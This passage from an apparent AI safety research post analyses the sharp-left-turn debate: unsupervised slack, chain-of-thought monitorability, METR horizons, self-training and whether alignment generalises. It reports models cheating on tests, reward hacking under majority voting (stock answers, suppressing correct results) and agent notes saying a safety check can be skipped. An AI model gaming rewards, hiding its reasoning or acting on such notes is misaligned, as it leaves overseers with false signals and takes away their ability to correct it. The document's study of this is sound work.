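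If each token counts as an update, a million-token task contains about 1,200 times fewer updates than a human generation. This comparison is crude because writing a token is different from changing a brain, but it's hard to find a way of counting that makes the delay in AI training as long as evolution's. The causal gap is also smaller because a training algorithm, unlike natural selection, changes the weights that produced the attempt.

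Stored memory partly reopens the causal gap. Suppose an agent has written in its memory file that a safety check is slow and can be skipped. Training might make the agent less inclined to write such notes, but the existing note would stay in the file, and a later copy of the agent could read and follow it. To remove the habit, developers would have to correct both the weights and the notes.

The delay is also longer after release. A model in use normally receives no rewards and its weights don't change, so a correction may not come until the next round of training, weeks or months later. Developers can still withdraw the model or change its instructions in the meantime if they notice a problem.

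Sheffield and colleagues discuss test-time training, in which a system repeatedly adjusts its weights while it works on a task instead of keeping them fixed. Such a system would have an inner learner much more like a brain, and how much slack it had would depend on whether anything outside it checked those adjustments.

### Is nested training still inefficient?

To support his claim that copying evolution's arrangement would waste compute, Pope cites experiments on nested training, in which one learning process runs inside another. His main example is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an outer loop searches for starting weights that let an inner loop learn new tasks quickly. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times more compute than the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute, and even without the inner loop. The network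 seemed to have already learned most of what it needed, so the inner loop added little.

Even a ratio of 40 is far below the billions in Pope's account of evolution. He thinks a gap of several orders of magnitude is implausible because developers have better uses for their compute. He also doubts that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. In his view, developers put most of their resources into one large learner rather than starting millions of small ones and deleting them.

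This still seems right as a claim about compute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates an attempt and then learns from the same tokens. Learning from a token takes a forward and a backward pass, which together need roughly three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone. So the outer loop (learning) uses at least as much compute as the inner loop (generating), provided that developers train on most of what the model writes. In evolution, by contrast, a brain runs for 20 years between small changes to its genes.

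But Pope's reason for expecting the pattern to last is weaker than it was in 2023. He assumed that developers would avoid a very inefficient process, and they have since adopted one. Ord estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Developers accepted this loss because reinforcement learning produced skills in long reasoning that more pretraining wasn't providing as cheaply. If an inner learner that updated itself for days produced something equally valuable, they might accept its inefficiency too. The meta-learning results show only that inner learning was unnecessary for the tasks researchers had tried by then, so it may still be necessary for work that takes months and depends on discoveries made along the way.

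### Reasoning that nobody can read

Developers can check a model's reasoning as well as whether it passes or fails at the end. Models that reason before answering usually write a chain of thought, which is their working in ordinary language that people or other AI systems can read. This gives overseers much more information than the reward does, as long as the important reasoning appears in the text.

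Models can do some multi-step reasoning without writing it out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death, without letting them write anything before answering. To get 168, a model has to recall 92 and 76 and add them inside the network. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao had expected such questions to remain difficult for models.

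*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning of this kind a design permits. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can carry out without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. It counts only steps that must happen one after another. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums then combined. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of nine: two steps for the first hidden layer, four for the second and three for the output.

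Strictly, the measure uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth.

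The design matters much more. Sheffield and colleagues use a slightly different definition, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and give an approximate formula for a standard model:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer and S is the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. If the model writes its reasoning down, the depth stays at 4,920 however long it reasons, because people can read each token. If it instead feeds its internal state back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing, the depth rises to nearly five million.

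Sheffield and colleagues find no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000. Companies don't usually publish the depth of closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Its chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', though the cause is unclear.

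Opaque serial depth is useful as a measure of slack partly because developers can calculate it before they train a model. They can also use it to identify a clearly dangerous design, in which a system stores internal states that nobody can read, retrieves them later and builds on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit to the depth of such a system in terms of the model's size. It could develop its ideas over many tasks without anyone seeing them, which is close to what Hallgren fears.

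However, the measure covers only the information available to a reader. It doesn't change with the time between rewards, so a model that writes a million tokens before its only reward can have the same depth as one that gets a reward after every sentence. Written notes don't add to it either, even if an agent has relied on them for a year without anyone reading them. Depth also measures what a model's design allows rather than what the model does with it. In their version, Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore whether training has garbled the chain of thought, because they want a number that developers can determine in advance. They recommend using depth alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model and what the model can do without writing.

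The result also depends on a judgement about which parts of a system people can interpret. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) apply the measure to a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them in rounds. They believe the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warn that extensive training on outcomes alone could make the internal states of future models much more opaque.

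### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. People sometimes treat this as how long an AI system can work alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

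An agent's time horizon measures its ability rather than its slack. An agent with a week-long horizon has little slack if engineers inspect its work every ten minutes, while one with a five-minute horizon has plenty if its owner leaves it running all month. The first agent could do much more with an unsupervised week, but its horizon doesn't show whether it will get one.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are uncertain and second-hand, as Faisal relies on a report in The Information. Faisal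 adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

METR's earlier estimates show how wide the uncertainty can be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered none of these values reliable, and that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The November update added longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of long tasks but not with the cheating.

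The tasks are also tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. On this evidence, agents succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours at most, far short of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The comparison with METR's chart is loose, since OpenAI estimates both success and task length by its own methods, but it is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of how long companies could sensibly leave an agent alone.

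The horizon may still affect slack indirectly, through training. A pass-or-fail result provides the most information when the model succeeds half the time, so developers have a reason to train on tasks near its 50% horizon. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about ten times as long after a year. If the number of tokens grows in proportion, an attempt that now takes a million tokens would take ten million, and its result would still provide at most one bit of information on average. Developers could prevent this by grading the work in stages, but they would have to grade ten times as many stages to keep the number of tokens between signals the same.

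## Can AI systems turn slack into new abilities, and are they given the chance?

To turn slack into new abilities, a system has to improve while nobody is correcting it. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They get no new data, but they come out knowing more mathematics.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating

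In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on them with no fixed end point. A taxi driver can do this by trying new routes, timing them, and looking for ways to shorten the best one so far. The driver would collect bad shortcuts along with good ones if he never timed his routes, and would have to start again each morning if he forgot them overnight.

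Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers only the first of the three ingredients. He reads Pope as arguing that humans transmit ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and that language models already do the same, so AI has no similar jump ahead of it. Byrnes replies that a system that only generates and transmits ideas can keep up with human knowledge, and even add to it, as long as a person picks out the good ideas and builds on them. Without that person, he expects nonsense to multiply. He thinks a system with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know.

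He also distinguishes selection that uses new evidence from outside, such as an experiment, from selection that uses discernment, his word for judging whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything else one knows. Natural selection relies entirely on outside evidence. Mathematicians built most of their subject by discernment, long before they had proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof.

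Byrnes takes the word "discernment" from essays on mathematical talent that distinguish it from quickness. Alexander Grothendieck, for example, felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, but he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics. Discernment also improves with practice. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are worth pursuing, even if nobody gives them the right answers.

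Byrnes quotes a simpler condition for autonomous learning from Pope. The learner must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them, and train itself on the best.

A made-up example shows how this can work at first and then stop working. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 right, and its judge accepts 18 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 42 accepted answers, 43% are right, so a model that learned to imitate them would do about twice as well as before. In the next round, though, all the model's mistakes are of the kind that fooled the judge. If the judge accepts all of them and still rejects a tenth of the right answers, only 40% of the accepted answers are right, and the model gets slightly worse with each round from then on.

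To avoid this, the judge has to improve too. Byrnes therefore thinks Pope's condition is correct but leaves out the most important thing about human discernment, which is that it improves without any outside source of truth.

The two also disagree about what limits progress. Pope expects AI systems to struggle to become competent in a new field without gathering new data from it, just as scientific theory goes only so far without experiments. Byrnes compares outside evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what the result means. In every science, some people have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and often the data needed already exists in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

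Byrnes raises an objection to his own view. The fields in which people have to rely on discernment, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have arguably made the least progress in the last fifty years. He thinks this is too strong but partly true. His best counterexample is mathematics, but it is unusual because any trained colleague can check a proof step by step, so other people correct a mathematician's discernment much more strictly than a philosopher's. The human record therefore supports using discernment to decide where to look, but it is weaker evidence that discernment can keep a whole field from going wrong when nothing else checks the results.

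### Were the three ingredients missing in 2025?

In January 2025, Byrnes claimed that no publicly available AI model had all three ingredients together to any significant degree. He thought the models lacked a way of selecting ideas that also accumulated the results, but he did not claim that they lacked discernment. In the published examples of o1's reasoning, the model sometimes detects that its explanation doesn't fit an error message and searches for another one.

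A person can permanently discard a belief they realise is wrong, and a healthy scientific community removes it from the next edition of the textbook. Byrnes thought that released models could correct themselves within a context but lost the correction when the context ended. Training changes a model permanently, but he considered it partly tied to existing human knowledge because the training problems had known answers. He allowed that unreleased models might already be starting to combine the three.

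The claim was reasonable for a released model with fixed weights and no stored memory. It is harder to judge for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. The agent's notes accumulate, but if it only adds to them, any errors remain. By Byrnes's standard, the agent would also need to find and remove its own bad notes.

The claim about training was more open to challenge. Four months later, two research groups published experiments in which models trained on their own output without human answers. Both groups used small open models, so the experiments show what this kind of training can do, but not how far it has gone in the largest systems.

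### A program as the judge

In the first experiment, a computer program checked the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model wrote programming puzzles for itself and then solved them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given two of these and has to work out the third. When the program is missing, the model is given half of the example inputs and outputs, and the program it writes has to work on the other half, so it can't just memorise the examples.

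Training began with one trivial program, which returns its input. The model then proposed new puzzles. The training system ran them in Python and discarded any that caused an error, used a forbidden package or gave different results when run twice. It also used Python to check the solutions.

The model earned a reward for proposing useful puzzles as well as for solving them. If it solves its own puzzle in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for proposing that puzzle is

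1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the model solves in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 7/8, one that it solves in seven gets 1/8, and one that it always or never solves gets nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

This design has all three of Byrnes's ingredients. The model generates puzzles and solutions, Python selects among them, and the results accumulate both in the model's weights and in a growing store of puzzles, which the model sees examples from when it invents new ones. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks:

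| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model had a higher combined average than earlier models of its size that had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. All four models improved in mathematics, although they had trained only on programs. Other models trained on coding problems chosen by people gained just 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

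Some of what looks like broad learning from a narrow source may be the recovery of skills the models already had. The 14-billion-parameter coding model started with a lower mathematics score than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 27.5. As a larger model from the same family, it could probably do more mathematics than its first score showed, and any training in careful reasoning might have brought out that ability.

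The experiment is also less independent of people than its title suggests. The models had learned from human text before the self-training began, and people chose the kinds of puzzle and the program that checked them. The experiment also didn't test discernment, because running Python code settled every question. The same method would work for chess or formal proofs, but no equivalent program can determine whether a business plan is sound.

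The experiments ran for only a few hundred training steps, too few to show whether the improvement has a ceiling. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest model appeared to level off. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the loop could repeat indefinitely, and larger models gained more, which is encouraging for that idea.

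### The model as its own judge

The second experiment had no outside judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems without their answers. In each training step, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each. The training algorithm treated the most common answer to each problem as correct and rewarded every attempt that gave it. This is a crude form of discernment, which relies on the tendency of a model's right answers to agree with each other while its mistakes differ.

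It worked surprisingly well at first. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained with the true answers, and its best score was about twice its score before training. On the third set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, its score initially rose just as fast. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. The same happened on one of the other sets when Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer.

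The model made 512 attempts per step, so by step 400 it had written more than 200,000 solutions, with no feedback on whether any were correct. It had as much informational slack as a learner can have, and it still improved. A model can therefore turn slack into better performance without outside correction, at least for a while.

As the model's accuracy fell, its reward suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues found that it was writing almost random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. This simple form of reward hacking maximises the model's reward, because a model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself.

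*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a particularly clear example. After 846 steps of training by majority vote on science problems, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a question about dissolving sucrose and τ₀/k for one about a spinning wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and received full reward. In these two cases, the model could still do the science but had learned not to report the result.

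Other experiments show the same problem. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's answers to competition problems came to agree with each other much faster when it trained with voting than with true answers, but the extra agreement didn't make the model more accurate. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models under majority voting.

*Co-rewarding* also offers a partial remedy by comparing a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. This method remained stable where simple voting collapsed. It can expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but not one that survives rephrasing. Another method, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), detects when correct answers are vanishing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce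 the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

These results closely fit Pope's condition, since the models improved until their judgement was no longer better than their answers. They also support Byrnes's point that a lasting process needs judgement that improves along with the ideas. But majority voting is a very weak test of Byrnes's view, because counting votes doesn't check whether an idea makes sense. A mathematician who noticed that every problem had the answer zero would become suspicious, and an AI system that did the same might keep improving for much longer.

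### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

A model can score higher without learning to do anything new. A taxi driver may know a shortcut but remember it on only one trip in 50. If training makes him take it every time, his average journey gets faster, but he knows no more about the town than before. If reinforcement learning only makes models use their existing abilities more reliably, each round of training leaves less unused ability to draw on, and the process cannot take a model far beyond its starting point.

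Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once.

A made-up test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

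| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training makes this model ten times as good on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. With one attempt at each problem, models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another test, training raised the average score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

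To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved on a school-level benchmark. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model already assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that comparison used only two competition problems. By contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved problems it could not solve before.

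The finding may not hold for all reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, or letting a model act and get feedback over many turns, might produce new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that a reply called ProRL argues for the first possibility: prolonged reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

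This is hard to settle with ordinary language models, because nobody knows everything in their training text. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore trained a model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. One rule might shorten *ae* to *c*, and another *bc* to *a*. The model first learned to apply these rules one at a time. Then, in reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if it used the right format and ended with the right letter. It could write at most 256 tokens, so the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time.

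After enough training, the model began to combine rules. For example, it went straight from *bae* to *a* instead of first turning *bae* into *bc*. These combined steps started to become common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the combined steps the model used were ones it had discovered earlier, which is accumulation in Byrnes's sense. At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

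Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that how a training method selects among attempts matters more than how much the model tries. They compared reinforcement learning with a method that imitates successful attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which 4 succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Imitation copies the shortcut along with everything else in the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning discourages it because it appears in 75% of failures but only 50% of successes. In the experiment, the imitating model also invented many shortcuts, but a large share were invalid.

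The base model failed partly because of the length limit, and with more room it might have solved some of the problems one rule at a time. But the trained model found a shorter method that it had never seen, and a similar experiment on simplifying logical circuits, with a 4-billion-parameter language model, had a similar result. The number of training rounds may also explain some of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. If combined steps don't appear until late, a short training run would show only sharpening. Rounds in one experiment aren't directly comparable with rounds in another, so this is a guess.

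Newer evidence from mathematics again favours sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. The researchers let the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but produced about nine-tenths of the full gain, raising the score to 18.4%. Just making the untrained model begin its solutions with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

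So the model already had most of what it needed, and training mainly changed a few decisions. Those decisions had large effects because everything the model wrote afterwards depended on them. Its solutions nearly doubled in length. The two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that training narrows what a model can do.

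For the sharp left turn, however, the distinction between sharpening existing skills and creating new ones matters less than it seems to. Suppose a project requires ten steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is one in ten billion, so in practice nobody would ever see it succeed. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it finishes 35% of the time. Sharpening existing skills can therefore let a model complete long tasks that were previously out of reach in practice, and if the model can learn from those successes, it has a new starting point for the next round of training.

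### What chance do developers give?

In both self-training experiments, researchers deliberately gave the model the chance to turn slack into new abilities by letting it write its own training data, changing its weights in response, and repeating the process hundreds of times. Shafayat and colleagues note that training by majority vote takes no more computing than training with true answers, because developers already generate 16 to 64 attempts per problem. It also takes less human effort, since nobody has to supply the answers. Developers who run short of problems with known answers have an obvious reason to try it.

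Majority voting can also drive test-time training, which gives a model the chance to turn slack into new abilities after its developers have finished training it. Shafayat and colleagues let a model train itself on the test questions before answering them, without seeing the correct answers, and its majority-vote answers improved. A product that worked this way would change slightly with every customer's problems, so it would no longer be the system its developers had tested.

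Checking can take little work when somebody knows some of the answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of solved problems, testing the model on them during training, and stopping when the score falls. If developers tested every 50 steps, the model could drift for at most 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, before they noticed. That would be soon enough to prevent the collapse on DAPO, which took hundreds of steps.

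Stopping at the peak is a safeguard, but it also gives up any further improvement. It also doesn't help much on problems that people can't solve, where developers would most like a self-improving system. Tests on solved problems would easily catch a model that answers zero to everything, but they would miss one that remains accurate on those problems and goes wrong only on the unsolved ones.

How developers should limit a system's chances to gain new abilities depends on whether Pope or Byrnes is right about what holds back progress. If Pope is right that new fields require new data, developers can limit an AI system by controlling its access to laboratories, customers and other sources of evidence. They could count its experiments to estimate its progress fairly well. Byrnes calls this way of measuring progress complete nonsense. If he is right, a system with good discernment could make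 discoveries from papers that are already public, and its developers would see only a long period of computation. They would then have to limit how long it works without review, or read what it writes.

A system's long time horizon on METR's tasks would not show that the system can accumulate discoveries, because it could finish a week's work on one task and start the next with the same weights and no notes. A weaker agent that kept and corrected its notes for a year might eventually learn more.

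In most work with AI, people still do some of the selecting. They decide which of a model's ideas to keep and what it should try next, so they can also notice when it is going in a direction they don't like. Byrnes is glad of this arrangement but doubts it will last. He is particularly critical of plans to have AI systems do most of the research on alignment. He accepts that AI tools could make human researchers about 50% more productive, but thinks a tenfold increase would require systems that already have all three ingredients, which are the systems the research was supposed to make safe.

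Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If an AI system does its part of a project in almost no time, people still do two-thirds of the work when productivity rises by 50%, but they can do only a tenth of it when productivity rises tenfold. They might keep the most important tenth, such as choosing the questions and judging the results, but then they would have to judge ten times as much work in the same time. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on about a third of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, so people probably still had a good deal to correct in October.

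Pope is less worried about AI systems that contribute to AI research. He expects progress to speed up noticeably once their contributions exceed those of people, but he thinks developers can experiment on current systems to learn about the risks, and adjust as they go. That depends on developers leaving enough time between improvements to find out what has changed. Nothing in the reward of the model trained on DAPO indicated a problem, since the reward was the highest it had ever been.

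## Does alignment hold when a system goes longer without correction?

When a model trains on the majority vote among its own answers, its accuracy can collapse while its reward keeps rising. Researchers disagree about whether alignment would hold up any better if a system went a long time without correction. Some expect alignment to be more robust than capabilities, because judging a result is usually easier than achieving it. The experiments provide only indirect evidence, since most of them changed something other than the time between corrections.

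### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* builds on the difference between judging an outcome and bringing it about. A passenger who can't drive can still tell whether the taxi has reached the station. Similarly, an AI system that learns to judge outcomes as people do can apply that judgement to plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Byrnes, who sets out this view before criticising it, says he is certainly against making a super-plague, though he doesn't know how to make one.

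Millidge draws part of his evidence from the reward models used in current training, which predict human ratings. A reward model is often just a small network or a single layer on top of a much larger language model, and it works well even though developers rarely put serious effort into it. Millidge also cites computer science, where many results suggest that checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. He sees the same pattern in young children, who know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can bring it about.

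The example of children is weaker than it looks, because a child judges by its own wishes, while an aligned system has to judge by somebody else's. Children are much less reliable at judging what their parents want. Reward models are better evidence because they predict other people's judgements. The layer they add to a language model is small, which suggests that the language model already contains most of the relevant knowledge and the layer only has to extract it.

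Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the parts of an agent that act without explicit planning. He also warns that a more powerful system could find any flaws in a reward model by optimising against it without restraint. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the top score to one bad plan in 10,000. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it over any good plan with a lower score. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases. Judgement that generalises well to typical new situations can therefore still fail in the situations that a capable system seeks out.

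In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues from the record of AI development. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings, and eleven advances in capabilities, such as a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Of the 88 ways to pair an advance with a technique, he expects none to interfere catastrophically. Giving a model a database to consult might disrupt the settings developers had chosen for training on ratings, but he thinks ordinary engineering would fix that. His main exception is tools that depend on a model's internal structure. He also wants researchers to test his expectations by applying an advance and measuring whether the alignment technique gets worse.

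Success in all 88 pairs would be reassuring about ordinary progress. But most of the advances on the list make training cheaper or more stable, and don't give a system options its developers never considered. Pope also relies on the general principle that training a model to act a certain way in one circumstance mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances, which offers little guidance about dissimilar ones.

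Pope is less confident about training models on the output of earlier models, because the effects may build up over several rounds. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode on related research, warns that unwanted traits could survive even if a misaligned model's visibly bad outputs are removed, either in subtler patterns or hidden until something triggers them. If so, overseers could read everything that passes from one model to the next and still correct only some of what is wrong.

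Two readers of Byrnes's review gave further reasons for optimism. One pointed out that language models learn from court decisions, philosophy books and millions of personal anecdotes, a far more detailed account of what people want than the few crude drives Ev gave humans. The other argued that goals based on concepts generalise further than goals based on sensations. Human drives respond to simple signals such as sweetness, partly because DNA has little room to specify anything more complicated, so ice cream can satisfy them even though it would not satisfy a goal of being well nourished. This is a good reason to expect AI developers to do better than Ev, if training attaches a model's goals to the right concepts.

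### Would the motive survive?

Byrnes accepts that a robust motive to be obedient or helpful could guide a system's decisions in a wide variety of situations, but he objects that the optimists assume such a motive. Training might instead produce one that works until the system starts generating its own ideas, selecting among them and building on the results. Each round of discovery gives the system new options and new ways of thinking about old ones, and the motive has to keep working after every round.

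Even a small risk of losing a motive at each major shift in what the system knows and can do adds up over many shifts. If a motive has a 99% chance of surviving each shift, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 shifts without correction. At 99.9% per shift, it would have a 90% chance. In the 99% case, if overseers checked after every ten shifts and repaired any damage, the motive would have about a 90% chance of being intact at each check. This assumes that the overseers would notice the damage and that the system would let them repair it. The chances may also not be independent, since a motive that survives the first ten shifts is probably more robust than average.

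Byrnes questions the reply that an AI system would make discoveries only about the problem people gave it, such as designing a protein. He asks what would stop it from also discovering new ways to satisfy its own drives. People who enjoy beautiful views once had to climb hills, but some now play the video game Zelda instead. Similarly, a system that training had made helpful might discover something that satisfied its drives more directly than helping people did.

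Soares takes a stronger position, which Byrnes reports from a discussion with Holden Karnofsky. Soares argues that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and would want to know how a particular system learned to make discoveries before deciding. He regards this step as neither safe by default nor doomed.

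Developers could also try to give a system an explicit goal, which Ev never managed with genetic fitness. Byrnes thinks this might work, but says there is no historical precedent for a learned concept serving as a permanent goal through endless rounds of discovery. The lack of precedent also limits the pessimists' evidence, because humans never had genetic fitness as an explicit goal, so we can't tell from their history whether such a goal would have lasted.

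The optimists' argument also doesn't cover some uses of AI. Byrnes imagines an AI system persuading governments to stop funding dangerous virus research. Human preferences led to that funding, so a system that only followed them would have no reason to object. It would need good judgement of its own, which a record of learning what people prefer wouldn't guarantee.

Byrnes mentions one way to avoid the problem, though he calls it a cop-out. People are generally happy to leave the future to the next generation, even though they don't know what it will choose. Developers could similarly give AI systems social and moral drives they approve of, then accept whatever the systems came to want after learning and reflection. Under this plan, the systems would go long stretches without correction. Byrnes doesn't think current training is likely to produce this.

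### Flaws that correct themselves

*AGI Ruin* argues that reality gives feedback about beliefs but not about goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, which studies the internals of AI models, extends this argument to a system that has finished training. Suppose a model wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with a 2. When it later designs a suspension bridge, its calculations are inconsistent, so it looks for the mistake and learns to ignore the habit. It does this without an overseer because the mistake stops it from achieving its goal.

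A flaw in its values might never cause that kind of trouble. Suppose training meant to make a model kind has also given it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model might notice this desire, but it would use its current values to decide whether to change it. It could drop the desire, keep it, or combine it with kindness into some new trait. The essay compares this to how people treat their own reactions. A student whose heart races in a maths test tries to calm down because the reaction gets in the way of passing, but few people try to correct their enjoyment of sex just because contraception has separated it from reproduction.

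If this is right, a long stretch without correction would widen the gap between capabilities and alignment even if nothing dramatic happened, because small flaws in the system's abilities would shrink as it worked while those in its values remained. One might object that a model could want to have the values its designers intended, and would then treat a mismatch as a mistake, just as it did with the logarithms. According to the essay, this is possible, but developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others. The optimists' case therefore depends on getting this one desire right at the start, though not every other value.

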